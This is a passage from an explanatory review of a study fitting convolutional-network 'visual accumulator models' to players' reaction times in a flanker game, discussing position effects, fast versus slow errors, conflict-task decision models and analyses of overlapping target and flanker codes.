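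Crowding near the edges should also reduce accuracy, mainly on incongruent trials, since confusing two birds does not change the answer when they point the same way. The published accuracy test combines congruent and incongruent trials, which would have made such an effect harder to find.

### Why a network might depend on position

The effect of a flock depends on where it appears, even though convolution applies the same weights everywhere, because units at the border of the image receive input that units in the middle do not. A 3-by-3 patch centred on a border pixel extends beyond the image, and the program fills the missing positions with zeros (padding).

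The VAM's network pads each of its six convolutional layers. It also halves the grid after each layer, so the area that padding affects widens quickly, from 4 pixels in from each border at the second layer to 16 at the fourth and 64 at the sixth. The image is 128 pixels wide, so by the sixth layer padding can affect the response to a flock anywhere in it.

*How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) showed that networks use padding to encode position. The researchers trained a small network to work out locations from the activity of VGG-16, a standard photograph classifier. The small network did much worse when they removed VGG-16's padding. A follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), examined how padding, position information and errors near the border are related. The first two layers of the VAM's network start from VGG-16's weights.

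Jaffe and colleagues found position information in their networks too. A simple classifier could predict the flock's position from a layer's activity, with accuracy rising up to the second-to-last layer. It did about equally well with the task-optimized networks, which had never received human RTs. For the convolutional layers, the researchers gave the classifier only each filter's strongest response in the image, without its location, so the strength of these responses must have varied with the flock's position. Padding or unevenness in the background picture could cause this variation.

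A network may also perform worse at positions that were rare in training. For a flock at the edge of the range, the training images include similar positions on only one side. Jaffe and colleagues randomly shifted the training images by at most two pixels, which would do little to make up for that.

The VAM has a more direct reason to be slow near the edges, since the reaction times it is trained on are slower there. Its layers carry information about position, so training can lower the drift rates at positions where the player was slow, whatever the cause. For example, if a player was slow on the right because they sat too far to the left of the screen, the VAM could learn to be slow on the right.

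Task-optimized networks can't have learned position effects from people, so they would better test whether image processing alone produces these effects. Jaffe and colleagues did not report how these networks' confidence varied with position. If confidence fell towards the edges, the network itself would be contributing to the curve.

### Flankers in object-recognition networks

Controlled experiments on crowding in networks began several years before the VAM. In *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017) trained small networks to recognise even-numbered handwritten digits at different distances from the centre of the image, then added odd-numbered digits as flankers. Accuracy fell as the flankers got closer to the target and as more were added. In ordinary convolutional networks, accuracy hardly changed with the target's position, apart from some effects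 of the image border.

The researchers also tested a network that imitated peripheral vision. It received 11 crops of each image, centred on the same point and each about 1.4 times as wide as the one before, and shrank them to 60 by 60 pixels. This made the middle of the image sharp and the outer parts coarse. The network could ignore flankers when the target was near the centre, but not further out. This effect of position disappeared when the researchers adjusted the contrast so that all the crops counted equally. The effect therefore depended on how strongly the sharp central crops influenced the answer, and coarse outer vision alone was not enough to produce it.

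Training with flankers helped only when the test used the same arrangement. Networks trained with flankers 120 pixels from the target did worse with flankers at 240 pixels than with no flankers. This may help explain why the task-optimized networks of Jaffe and colleagues, which had seen all seven layouts in training, showed no accuracy cost from incongruent flankers. They might well show a cost on a layout they had never seen.

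Lonnqvist, Clarke and Chakravarthi (2019), in *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks*, argued that the networks in that study were too small, and suspected that repeatedly sampling the centre gave them an unnatural preference for central objects. They tested larger networks of three designs. Each network learned to identify eight letters, shown one at a time and always at the same place, halfway between the centre and the side of the image. The researchers then added flanking letters at various distances and angles. In many of the tests, they also made the image less sharp away from its centre.

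The simplest design identified 97% of the letters when they stood alone, but at most 35% with a single flanker. Moving the flanker away barely helped. By extrapolation, the flanker would have had to be 218 pixels from the target to have no effect, which is almost the full width of the image. Bouma's law gives about 29 pixels for people. Flankers affected the most advanced design, a 121-layer network, much less. However, these networks had never been shown two letters together, so their training did not require them to ignore one.

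Inner flankers usually impaired the networks most, while in human crowding outer flankers do the most harm. Inner flankers also have the largest effect on response conflict in people, but the networks' errors don't look like conflict, because the networks named the flanker hardly more often than any other letter. By contrast, most of the VAM's errors on incongruent trials are in the flankers' direction.

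Flankers below the target also reduced accuracy more than those above it. Lonnqvist and colleagues had trained the networks to recognise photographs of ruins and neighbourhoods as well as letters, and suspected that the lower half of the photographs held more useful detail. When they trained a network with the photographs upside down, accuracy was nearly the same with flankers above the target (59.7%) as below it (59.4%). Where flankers most impair a network can therefore depend on what its training images contained at each position.

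### When more flankers help

Adding flankers can reduce crowding in people, an effect psychologists call uncrowding. In a standard demonstration, a person judges whether the lower of two short vertical lines is shifted to the left or the right. A square around the lines makes this much harder, but a row of more squares on either side makes it easier again.

*Beyond Bouma's window* explains that extra flankers are a problem for ordinary convolutional networks because each layer merges information from neighbouring places, so more flankers add more unwanted information. People seem to see the row of squares as a group and separate it from the lines.

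Doerig, Schmittwilken and colleagues (2020), in *Capsule networks as recurrent models of grouping and segmentation*, trained several network designs in the same way, never showing them the lines and the squares together. Capsule networks produced uncrowding, but ordinary convolutional networks and two versions with recurrent connections did not. In a capsule network, groups of units repeatedly compare their predictions about which larger object they belong to, so the network can assign the squares to one object and the lines to another.

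Uncrowding also takes time in people. Doerig and colleagues surrounded the lines with drawings of boxes and showed the display for 20 to 640 ms. The boxes interfered at durations up to about 100 ms, and less and less at longer durations. The capsule networks likewise improved with more rounds of comparison.

*A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* argues that researchers should reject any model of object recognition that does not show both crowding and uncrowding. This is a reasonable requirement for a general model of human vision. The VAM would probably not meet it, because it is an ordinary convolutional network with no grouping mechanism. Yet it still predicts fairly well which layouts of birds slow a player down. It can learn the average RT for each of seven familiar layouts without grouping the birds as people do.

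### Networks with human-like peripheral vision

Recent models use peripheral blur to predict people's reaction times. In *Predicting Reaction Time to Comprehend Scenes with Foveated Scene Understanding Maps*, Wen, Skaza and colleagues (2025) made more than 100 versions of each photograph, each sharp around a different point and blurrier farther from it. A vision-language model then described the original and every blurred version in words. If the descriptions of the blurred versions were close to that of the original, a single glance at almost any point was enough to understand the scene; otherwise, a person would probably have to look around.

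The researchers turned these comparisons into one difficulty score per scene. Across 277 scenes, the score correlated at 0.47 with how long 17 people took to feel able to describe the scene, and at 0.51 with how many eye movements they made. Measures of visual clutter and complexity, which don't account for where a person is looking, predicted both significantly less well.

*Exploring a Specialized Eccentricity-Based Deep Neural Network Model to Simulate Visual Search* (Jain, 2025) uses eccNET, an earlier network that samples the image more coarsely away from the point of gaze. The network searches a display by fixating one place after another, and Jain converted the number of fixations into a reaction time.

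Both models deal with tasks in which people look around for some time, and neither study tested flankers. Someone could apply the same idea to Lost in Migration by blurring the parts of each image away from the middle of the window before giving it to the network. If task-optimized networks then became less confident towards the edges, roughly matching the pattern of players' slowing, loss of sharpness would be a plausible cause of both.

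### How to separate the causes

For people, the most useful experiment would control where they look. An eye tracker would confirm that participants were looking at a marked point, and the flock would appear for about 100 ms, too briefly for an eye movement to reach it. The marked point would sometimes be left of centre. If the slowest positions moved with it, the cause would be distance from the point of gaze. If they stayed at the edges of the window, the cause would be something else, such as players expecting the flock near the middle.

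The experimenter could then enlarge the birds at greater eccentricities, as Zhang and Fries did with their dots, or increase only the distance between them. Wider spacing reduces crowding without making each bird easier to see on its own, so crowding would be the better explanation if wider spacing removed most of the slowing.

The obvious way to test the VAM is to hold out positions. Jaffe and colleagues held out trials at random, so each model had already learned from the player's RTs in every bin. A researcher could instead train the model without any trials from the rightmost bin, then test its predictions for that bin. If it predicted slow RTs there, it could not simply have memorised them, though it might have generalised from the left edge. Leaving out both outer bins would rule out that generalisation.

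Even then, the cause might be the network's padding at the image border. One test would be to add a wide margin of plain background around every image, in training and testing, which would keep the flock far from the border without changing the birds or the RTs. If a model trained this way no longer predicted slow responses in the bins it had never seen, its earlier success would have come from the image border, which has no counterpart in the player's eye.

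## Why do people make fast errors when the fitted network makes slow ones?

The fitted networks make roughly as many errors as people do on incongruent trials, but not at the same reaction times (RTs). Jaffe and colleagues used conditional accuracy functions to compare how accurate the players and their visual accumulator models (VAMs) were at different RTs. On average, the players were less accurate when they responded faster, whereas the models were less accurate when they responded more slowly.

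Fast errors are normal in the flanker task. In Lost in Migration, players' errors on incongruent trials were faster than their correct responses and faster than their errors on congruent trials.

The mismatch also affects the RT congruency effect, because Jaffe and colleagues calculated it from correct responses only. Suppose 5% of a player's incongruent responses are errors, and those errors are 100 ms faster than the correct responses. Leaving them out raises the player's mean incongruent RT by 5 ms. If the model makes errors at the same rate but they are 100 ms slower than its correct responses, leaving them out lowers its mean by 5 ms. The player and the model could have the same mean RT over all incongruent trials and still have congruency effects that differ by 10 ms.

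### Why fixed drift rates produce slow errors

In the VAM's linear ballistic accumulator (LBA), the random drift rates for a trial stay constant until one counter reaches the threshold.

Suppose an incongruent image has a mean drift rate of 2 per second for the target's direction and −1 for the flankers' direction, both with a standard deviation (SD) of 1. Let both counters start 0.8 units below the threshold, with a non-decision time of 250 ms, and ignore the other two responses. The RT then depends only on the winner's drift rate, so each RT requires a particular draw:

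| RT | Drift rate needed | Compared with the target's mean | Compared with the flankers' mean | Accuracy at this RT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 517 ms | 3.0 | 1 SD above | 4 SDs above | 99.95% |
| 650 ms | 2.0 | equal | 3 SDs above | 99.4% |
| 1,050 ms | 1.0 | 1 SD below | 2 SDs above | 96.5% |
| 1,850 ms | 0.5 | 1.5 SDs below | 1.5 SDs above | 93.3% |

A fast error occurs only when the drift rate drawn for the flankers' direction is exceptionally high, whereas a slow error can occur when that rate is only fairly high and the target's is low. The flankers' response therefore wins mostly on trials where the target's drift rate is low, and those trials are slow whichever response wins.

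Differences between images also tend to make the network's errors slower than its correct responses. If the network gives one incongruent image a lower target drift rate than another, responses to that image will be slower and less accurate, so a larger share of the errors will come from the slower image.

The LBA's random starting levels work against this trend, since a counter that starts near the threshold can finish early. But the counter still has to rise, and in the example the flankers' counter has a positive drift rate on just 16% of trials, averaging about 0.5 per second on those trials. The fitted models also had random starting levels, yet they still made slow errors. Their training data included the players' fast errors, and the training objective favored accurate predictions of when those errors occurred, so the problem is probably the form of the model.

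Jaffe and colleagues point out that other accumulators could replace the LBA, including the standard diffusion model. That change alone would not be enough. If a diffusion model has a constant drift rate and starts midway between its two thresholds, the ratio of correct responses to errors is the same at every speed:

correct / errors = e^(2μb/σ²),

where μ is the drift rate, b the distance from the start to either threshold and σ the strength of the random noise. Its conditional accuracy function is flat. If the drift rate also varies from trial to trial, errors become slow, as they do in the LBA.

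### A spotlight that narrows

Several theories explain fast errors by proposing that the flankers' influence fades during the trial. In White, Ratcliff and Starns's 2011 shrinking spotlight model, attention starts wide and narrows onto the target. The spotlight is a bell curve centred on the target, and each arrow gets a share of attention equal to the area of the curve above it.

If every arrow is one unit wide and the curve's standard deviation at time t is s, the shares are:

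- target: Φ(0.5/s) − Φ(−0.5/s)
- each inner flanker: Φ(1.5/s) − Φ(0.5/s)
- each outer flanker: 1 − Φ(1.5/s)

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The width s falls by a constant amount r every millisecond. The drift rate at each moment is the strength of the visual evidence, p, multiplied by the sum of the shares. On incongruent trials, the flankers' shares count as negative in this sum.

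Lin and Shields (2026), in *Distinguishing the Attentional Mechanisms of Distinct Mindfulness States*, started their fits around values from earlier work: an initial width of 1.8, narrowing of 0.017 per millisecond and p = 0.6. On an incongruent trial, these give:

| Time since the decision began | Target's share | Flankers' share | Drift rate (per ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 22% | 78% | −0.34 |
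| 50 ms | 40% | 60% | −0.12 |
| 80 ms | 74% | 26% | +0.29 |
| 106 ms onwards | 100% | 0% | +0.60 |

For the first 62 ms the evidence moves towards the wrong response on average, and noise can carry it over the wrong threshold during that time. A slower decision benefits from the later, better evidence. On a congruent trial all the shares are positive and add up to 1, so the drift rate is 0.60 throughout.

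Lin and Shields used the model to compare two kinds of meditation in 29 people. After ten minutes of recorded instructions to focus on the breath, the fitted spotlight started narrower but narrowed more slowly. Those changes have opposite effects on how long the flankers influence responses, so an average congruency effect could easily have hidden both.

### Attention that switches

In the dual-stage two-phase model (Hübner, Steinhauser and Lehle, 2010), attention improves in one step. Poole, Grange and Milne (2025), in *Can location cues facilitate attentional suppression?*, explain that the model runs two diffusion processes at the same time. One chooses the response, at first using evidence from both the target and the flankers. The other chooses which item to attend to. If an item is chosen before a response, the response process continues from its current level with a new drift rate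 based on that item.

For example, the target might contribute 3 units per second and incongruent flankers −2, so the evidence rises at 1 unit per second in the first phase. Once the model has selected the target, the rate might increase to 8. Responses made before this increase are the most likely to be wrong. Occasionally the model selects a flanker instead, and the evidence then moves toward the wrong threshold.

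It is still unclear whether attention narrows gradually or switches. Poole and colleagues list comparisons that favour each model. Studies that track mouse movements support gradual narrowing, while recordings of muscle activity support a switch. Hübner and Töbel (2012), in *Does Attentional Selectivity in the Flanker Task Improve Discretely or Gradually?*, ran four experiments and found that the better model depended on the time between one response and the next stimulus. An advantage for either model in one experiment is therefore weak evidence about attention in general. For the VAM, the dispute matters less than the models' shared feature, a drift rate that improves within the trial.

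### A pulse from the flankers

The Diffusion Model for Conflict tasks (DMC), which Ulrich and coworkers introduced in 2015, adds the outputs of a controlled route for the target and an automatic route for the flankers, without specifying how attention moves. The controlled route has a constant drift rate. The automatic route produces a pulse of activation that rises quickly and then fades because it decays or the person suppresses it.

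In its most common form, the total evidence at time t is

X(t) = μt ± A(t/τ)e^(1 − t/τ) + σB(t),

where μ is the controlled drift rate, A the height of the pulse, τ the time of its peak and σB(t) the random noise. The pulse has a plus sign on congruent trials and a minus sign on incongruent ones.

Janczyk and colleagues illustrate the model with μ = 5 per second, A = 0.15, τ = 70 ms, thresholds at 0.5 and −0.5 and a non-decision time of 300 ms. Without the noise, an incongruent trial then develops like this:

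| Time since the decision began | Controlled route | Automatic route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| 30 ms | 0.15 | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| 70 ms | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.20 |
| 100 ms | 0.50 | −0.14 | 0.36 |
| 120 ms | 0.60 | −0.13 | 0.47 |

On an incongruent trial, the two routes cancel out at first. The total then climbs as the target's evidence keeps growing while the pulse levels off and fades. It reaches the correct threshold at about 125 ms, for an RT of 425 ms. On a congruent trial, the pulse adds to the target's evidence and the total reaches 0.5 at 70 ms, for an RT of 370 ms, so the congruency effect is 55 ms.

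Noise makes some decisions end much earlier or later than this. Over the first 30 ms, the average total rises at about 1.2 units per second, compared with 4 per second over the first 120 ms. If σ is 1, the formula for a constant drift rate gives an accuracy of 77% at a rate of 1.2 and 98% at a rate of 4. These figures are rough because DMC's drift rate is not constant, but they show why the earliest responses on incongruent trials are the least reliable.

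### Where DMC fits and where it struggles

DMC can produce both rising and falling delta functions, depending mainly on when the pulse peaks. An early pulse has mostly faded by the time a slow response is made, so the congruency effect shrinks as RT grows. A later pulse affects slow responses more than fast ones. According to Janczyk and colleagues, the fitted peak usually comes before 100 ms in the Simon task and between 100 and 150 ms in the flanker task, so the 70 ms peak in the example is early for a flanker task.

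The pulse explains only part of the human error pattern. Janczyk and colleagues find that people's fast errors are often more pronounced than DMC predicts, and they recommend adding a random starting point when this happens. The evidence then starts closer to the wrong threshold on some trials, so the flankers' early influence can more easily carry it across. Without a random starting point, the model overestimated accuracy among the fastest incongruent responses. In simulations, omitting it also distorted the estimates of other parameters, including the threshold, which was estimated too low.

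That distortion is also a reason to be careful with the VAM's settings, since the VAM misses the fast errors altogether. Janczyk and colleagues describe a DMC analysis of 1,800 people aged 21 to 80 who played an online game similar to a flanker task. In that analysis, older players had higher thresholds, longer non-decision times, lower controlled drift rates and later pulses. The VAMs fitted to older players showed the same differences in non-decision time and drift rate, but no detectable difference in response caution. Practice or the choice of accumulator may explain the disagreement.

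DMC has other problems. When the pulse peaks as late as it does in flanker tasks, the model predicts a larger congruency effect for targets that are harder to process. But when experimenters changed the target's colour saturation, the effect stayed about the same. The standard version also gives the pulse the same height on congruent and incongruent trials. When Evans and Servant let the two heights differ, the pulse on congruent trials was close to zero for many people, which suggests that flankers hinder people much more often than they help.

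After the pulse peaks on an incongruent trial, the automatic route adds evidence against the flankers' response, even though the flankers on the screen have not changed. Lee and Sewell consider this implausible. In their revised model, both routes keep supplying evidence and the weight shifts from the automatic to the controlled one. But to produce falling delta functions, the weights must shift at different rates on congruent and incongruent trials, so the person would need to know the kind of trial from the start. López and Pomi keep the pulse, but in their model the controlled route suppresses the automatic one as the controlled route becomes more active, producing a pulse-like shape. This model fits human data no better than DMC, but it shows that the pulse could come from a simple mechanism.

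Estimating the pulse takes a lot of data. Janczyk and colleagues recommend at least 100 to 200 trials of each kind per person, and 200 to 500 if the timing of the pulse matters. The Lost in Migration players have about 12,500 of each. The number of responses is a more awkward problem. The game has four, but DMC has only two thresholds, usually one for the correct response and one for all errors, so it could predict when a player makes an error but not whether the error is in the flankers' direction.

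### Timing or visual codes?

Jaffe and colleagues trace the accuracy effect to overlap between the network's codes for target and flanker direction. The missing fast errors led one of the *eLife* reviewers to suspect that this overlap may have developed only because the model had no other way to fit the data. In models like DMC, interference comes from changes in the flankers' influence over time. The VAM can't represent such changes, so its network has to account for every congruency effect through constant drift rates.

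As an alternative, the reviewer imagines a convolutional network joined to DMC. The visual codes would stay the same throughout the trial, while a filter in the decision stage would change which information that stage uses. Interference would then not require the codes to be arranged in any special way.

In their reply, Jaffe and colleagues separate the question of why some people have larger average congruency effects than others from the question of why a single person's errors depend on speed. They argue that overlapping codes can explain the differences between people, whatever explains the timing of errors, and that the two mechanisms could work together. For instance, overlap could let the flankers interfere, while narrowing attention limits how long the interference lasts. The reviewer was not convinced that the questions are separate, because a wrong account of how each person's errors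 arise could also distort the account of the averages.

The reviewer's alternative is plausible, but fast errors do not show that the change happens in the decision stage. In the shrinking spotlight model, the amount of visual evidence each arrow contributes changes, and this could equally happen in the visual stage. The two mechanisms are compatible, as the reply says, but this is not evidence that both are at work.

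A direct test could start with a network trained only on correct answers and then frozen. A simple classifier can decode both the target's and the flankers' direction from such a network. A researcher could feed these two signals into a decision stage with a controlled and an automatic route, and fit only that stage to each player's responses. If this model predicted held-out choices and RTs as well as one whose network was also fitted to that player's responses, the congruency effect would not require a change in the visual codes. If its predictions were clearly worse, such a change would probably matter.

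### What a network with time in it would need

To make fast errors, a model like the VAM would need drift rates that change within the trial, with the flankers' influence strongest at the beginning. Recurrent connections could make the network's outputs change over time, but they wouldn't guarantee that the flankers' influence would be strongest early. If the network isolated the target first and the flankers' influence grew later, its errors would still be slow.

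Some experiments also change the display during a trial. *Dynamic modulation of spatial selection*, a 2025 study with four versions of the flanker task, found that the congruency effect depends on the exact timing of the target and flankers and on changes in their contrast. The VAM takes a single still image as input, so it can't represent flankers that appear before the target.

Drift rates that changed during a trial would also make training harder, because the LBA's exact formula would no longer apply. For DMC, researchers have usually simulated 10,000 to 100,000 trials per condition, though newer software calculates the probabilities numerically. An ordinary fit needs these calculations only for the congruent and incongruent conditions, but in an image-computable model every image can have its own drift rates. Training one VAM takes 12,800 updates, each with 256 trials and 10 random draws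 of the accumulator's settings, so the program evaluates the formula about 33 million times. Even a fast numerical method could be too slow for that.

Jaffe and colleagues suggest using a recurrent convolutional network for vision and building on task-DyVA, a 2023 model from the same research group, for the decision. Task-DyVA replaces the accumulator with a neural network whose internal state changes from moment to moment and carries over from one trial to the next. The researchers trained a separate model for each of 140 people on sequences of stimuli and RTs from a task-switching game, in which each stimulus has two features and a cue tells the player which one to respond to. People are slower just after the cue changes and when the two features call for different responses.

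The fitted task-DyVA models reproduced both the slowing after a task switch and the slowing on incongruent trials. Versions trained only to perform the task well did not slow down after a switch and had a congruency effect of less than 1 ms, so here too the human pattern appeared only after training on human data. But the fitted models were right 99% of the time, compared with 96% for the players, and their accuracy showed no reliable congruency effect. A state that changes over time is therefore not enough to produce human-like errors. Task-DyVA also receives a coded description of each stimulus instead of an image, so it would need a visual network before anyone could test it on Lost in Migration.

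Janczyk and colleagues mention no image-computable version of DMC in their 2026 review. The closest model they describe is Gheza and Kool's, in which a neural network feeds a diffusion process. Gheza and Kool used it to study how people adapt after conflict in a task where up to three irrelevant features can agree with the target.

A simpler approach would be to show an existing task-optimized network the same image several times, through a window that narrows onto the central bird, and pass each output to an accumulator. The window alone would probably not produce fast errors, because these networks are just as accurate on incongruent images as on congruent ones when the whole flock is in view. The first views would also have to be blurred or noisy enough to make the target's direction uncertain.

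## What inside the network produces flanker interference?

Jaffe and colleagues examined every layer of the 75 fitted visual accumulator models (VAMs) and found that the codes for target direction and flanker direction overlap more in networks with a larger accuracy congruency effect. They found almost no support for a more obvious explanation, that some networks retain more information about the flankers than others. The overlap result is a correlation, and it doesn't extend to the congruency effect in reaction time (RT).

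### Decoding a direction from a layer

The researchers recorded how each layer of a network responded to its player's held-out images. As in their test for position information, they kept only each filter's strongest response in the convolutional layers, which gives 64 numbers for the first layer and 256 for the sixth. In the fully connected layer they used all 1,024 units. (For simplicity, "unit" here covers filters too.)

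Jaffe and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to identify the target's direction from these numbers. For each of the four directions, the classifier multiplies every unit's activity by a weight specific to that direction and adds up the results. The direction with the highest total is its answer. They used only incongruent images, because on congruent ones the classifier could get the target's direction from the flankers.

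The classifier got 27% right in the first layer (chance is 25%), below 50% in the second, above 90% in the third and at least 97% in the fourth. One likely reason for the jump is that units in deeper layers take in more of the image. A unit in the second layer receives input from a patch 8 pixels across, and a unit in the third from a patch 18 pixels across, which is more likely to include a bird's neighbours.

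The flankers' direction could also be decoded from the third layer with over 90% accuracy. Accuracy fell somewhat in the later layers but stayed fairly high. High decoding accuracy shows that a layer contains the information in an accessible form, but not that later layers use it.

### Information in single units

The second measurement is mutual information, which is how much a single unit's activity reduces uncertainty about a direction. For a unit's activity u, sorted into ten levels, and a direction s, it is

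I = Σ p(u,s) log₂[p(u,s) / (p(u)p(s))],

summed over all combinations of level and direction. Jaffe and colleagues divide it by the uncertainty about the direction alone, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

One of the *eLife* reviewers asked what a value of 0.1 would mean. Four equally likely directions have an uncertainty of 2 bits. A unit that is active whenever the target points up and silent otherwise provides 0.81 bits of information about the direction, or 0.41 when divided by the 2 bits. A value of 0.1 is about a quarter of what that unit provides.

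Single units carried the most information about the target in the middle convolutional layers. This information fell from the fourth layer to the sixth, then rose sharply in the fully connected layer. The proportion of units that responded most to one direction also peaked in the fourth layer. But decoding accuracy stayed high throughout, so the information in the fifth and sixth layers must have been spread over many units.

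For example, suppose unit A's activity is the flock's horizontal position, from 0 to 10, plus 1 if the target points up, and unit B's activity is the position alone. You can learn little about the target's direction from either unit alone, but A minus B is always 1 if the target points up and 0 if it doesn't.

### Do networks with less flanker information show less interference?

Many theories of conflict tasks attribute interference to incomplete suppression of irrelevant information. If they are right, networks with the most flanker information should show the largest congruency effects.

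Jaffe and colleagues tested this with both measurements, decoding accuracy and single-unit information, in all seven layers. Across the 75 models, they correlated each measurement in each layer with the RT effect and with the accuracy effect, for a total of 28 correlations. Only the correlation between single-unit flanker information in the third layer and the accuracy effect was significantly positive.

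This counts against the suppression hypothesis, but a network could weaken the flankers' signal considerably without much change in either measurement. The network has no noise, so a classifier might still decode the flankers' direction perfectly even if their signal were only a tenth as strong. The researchers also rescaled every unit's activity to the same spread before training the classifier, which removes differences in strength between units. Mutual information has a similar weakness, because it doesn't change when all of a unit's responses are halved.

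Another test by Jaffe and colleagues seems to show that the flankers strongly affect how the network encodes the target. They trained the target classifier on images whose flankers all pointed the same way, such as down, and tested it on images whose flankers pointed other ways. Accuracy reached only about 60% in the deepest layers, which they attribute to the flankers' influence.

But using only incongruent images would also keep the score low. If all the flankers in the training images point down, none of the targets do, so the classifier can't learn to recognise a downward target. About a third of the test images have a downward target, assuming the directions are equally common, so the highest possible score is about 67%. A score of 60% is close to that limit, which suggests that the target code changes fairly little when the flankers change.

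### How the overlap between two codes is measured

After the suppression hypothesis failed, the researchers examined how the codes for the target's direction and the flankers' direction were related. A layer's activity can be represented as a point in a space with one axis for each unit. Changing the direction of the target or the flankers moves this point, and the angle between the two movements determines how much the signals mix.

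With only two units, the space is a flat sheet. Suppose the target moves the point 3 steps towards the correct answer along a line called the target axis. The flankers move it 2 steps along an axis of their own, in the helpful direction on congruent trials and in the opposite direction on incongruent ones. A later layer that reads only the target axis would then receive:

| Angle between the axes | Flanker signal on the target axis | Total on a congruent trial | Total on an incongruent trial |
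|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 60° | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 90° | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The share of the flanker signal that falls on the target axis is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is half at 60° and zero at 90°. The flanker signal is 2 steps long in every row, and a classifier could decode the flankers' direction perfectly at both angles. Two networks can therefore have the same information about the flankers but differ greatly in how much it interferes.

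The game has four directions, so the classifier's weights give four arrows for the target and four for the flankers. Each set of arrows spans a *subspace*, the equivalent of a line or a plane in more dimensions. To compare two subspaces, one finds the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. One then repeats the search among the directions perpendicular to those already used, until none are left. The results are called the principal angles. In practice a program computes their cosines directly, as the singular values of

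Q_T Q_Fᵀ,

where the rows of Q_T and Q_F are perpendicular arrows of length 1 that span the target and flanker subspaces.

The subspace alignment is the average of the cosines. It is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are completely perpendicular, or *orthogonal*. For example, cosines of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 give an alignment of 0.5.

### More overlap, more errors

Alignment was high in the third layer and fell in later ones. Jaffe and colleagues think the networks first learn a common code for the direction of any bird and then separate the target from the flankers. They do not interpret the alignment in the first two layers, where the classifier can hardly find the target.

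Part of the fall may come from the size of the layers, because random vectors are closer to perpendicular in higher-dimensional spaces. Two unrelated four-dimensional subspaces have an average cosine of about 0.15 in a layer of 128 units, but only about 0.05 in a layer of 1,024. The third, fourth and fifth layers all have 128 filters, so layer size would not explain a fall between them.

The main finding is that, when models were compared at the same layer, those with higher alignment had larger accuracy congruency effects. The published text is inconsistent about where this begins. One sentence gives the fourth convolutional layer as the starting point but cites significant results for "layers 3–7". The plots of individual models start at the fourth layer, so the third is the doubtful one.

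With 75 models and a correction for seven tests, a correlation of about 0.3 is statistically significant, though it would account for only about a tenth of the variation between models.

Jaffe and colleagues propose that the last step of the network reads mainly from the target subspace. If some of the flanker signal lies in that subspace, it raises the drift rate for the flankers' direction, and the network gives that response more often.

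Alignment did not correlate with the RT effect in any layer. This is possible because the VAM's counters are independent, so the flankers can speed up the counter for the wrong response without slowing the counter for the right one. But the overlap account does not explain why some networks slow down more than others on incongruent trials, and this slowing is the effect most flanker studies are about.

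### How the two kinds of network differ inside

The task-optimized networks made no more errors on incongruent images than on congruent ones, so on this account their codes should overlap less. They did, in every layer from the third onwards. The researchers found several other differences, mostly in the fifth and sixth layers:

| Measurement | Task-optimized networks compared with VAMs | Layers |
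|---|---|---|
| Subspace alignment | Lower | Third onwards |
| Dimensionality | Lower | Fifth and sixth, and slightly in the last |
| Information about target and flankers in single units | Higher | Fifth and sixth |
| Units tuned to one target direction | More | Fifth and sixth |
| Decoding accuracy for target and flankers | Similar | Fifth and sixth |
| Decoding accuracy for layout | Lower | Fifth and sixth |

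Dimensionality is the number of independent ways in which a layer's activity varies. Jaffe and colleagues measure it with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where each λ is the amount of variation along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If activity varies equally along two directions and not at all along others, the ratio is 2. If 90% of the variation lies along one direction and 10% along the other, it is 1.2. Before calculating it, the researchers subtract the average activity for each target direction. The ratio therefore measures how activity varies among images with the same target, for instance with the position and layout of the flock.

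Comparing the VAMs with the task-optimized networks strengthens the case against suppression. Single units in the task-optimized networks carried more information about the flankers than those in the VAMs, yet the flankers did not cause the task-optimized networks to make more errors.

However, the VAMs the researchers examined had trained for eight times as many updates as the task-optimized networks, and longer training alone could change the codes in the late layers. Repeating the measurements on task-optimized networks trained for as long as the VAMs would show whether it did.

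### "Richer" or "more complex"?

In an earlier version of the study, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that the VAMs may learn "richer" representations than the task-optimized networks. One reviewer, playing devil's advocate, objected that the VAM could equally be seen as a poor performer whose congruency effects are strange artifacts, and that its higher dimensionality might be a side effect of performing poorly. Another pointed out that a network sometimes classifies a photograph by its background, and asked whether anyone would call its representations richer than a person's for that reason. Jaffe and colleagues agreed and changed "richer" to "more complex".

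A task-optimized network can discard everything except the target's direction, whereas a VAM has to retain information about layout and position because it must reproduce the player's errors and the way RT varies with both. The lower decoding accuracy for layout in the task-optimized networks is consistent with this difference.

Jaffe and colleagues suggest that models trained on behaviour may be better models of the cortex, where high-dimensional codes are common. They also note that dimensionality rises and then falls across the visual areas of rats, as it does across the layers of the VAM. But image classifiers, which are not trained on behaviour, show a similar rise and fall, and the task-optimized networks show a weaker one. This pattern is therefore poor evidence that training a network on human behaviour makes it more like a brain.

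A useful control would be to fit VAMs to simulated players who are as slow and make as many errors as the real players, but whose responses don't depend on the flankers. If the codes in these models overlapped as much as those in the VAMs fitted to real players, the overlap would come from learning noisy responses in general rather than from learning flanker interference.

### Does overlap cause the errors?

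The evidence that the overlap produces flanker interference consists of correlations across the 75 models and the difference between the two kinds of network. Nobody has changed the overlap in a network and measured the effect on its errors.

The direction of cause is hard to establish because both quantities depend on the player. If a player often presses the key for the flankers' direction, a model trained on that player's responses has to let the flanker signal reach its output, which may increase the overlap. The player's overall error rate could also affect both quantities. Players who make more errors of every kind have more room for a large accuracy effect, and their models may have less orderly codes. Comparing models with similar overall accuracy could test this.

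The last layer's correlation is also less informative than it looks. Each drift rate is a weighted sum of that layer's activity, and the accuracy effect depends largely on the drift rate for the flankers' direction. If the target subspace matches those weights, as Jaffe and colleagues assume, overlap in the last layer is nearly another measure of that drift rate. The correlations in the fourth to sixth layers are better evidence because several processing steps separate those layers from the response.

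The model's missing dynamics are a further reason for caution, because a decision stage that changed over time might produce interference without any overlap.

### Separate codes in the brain

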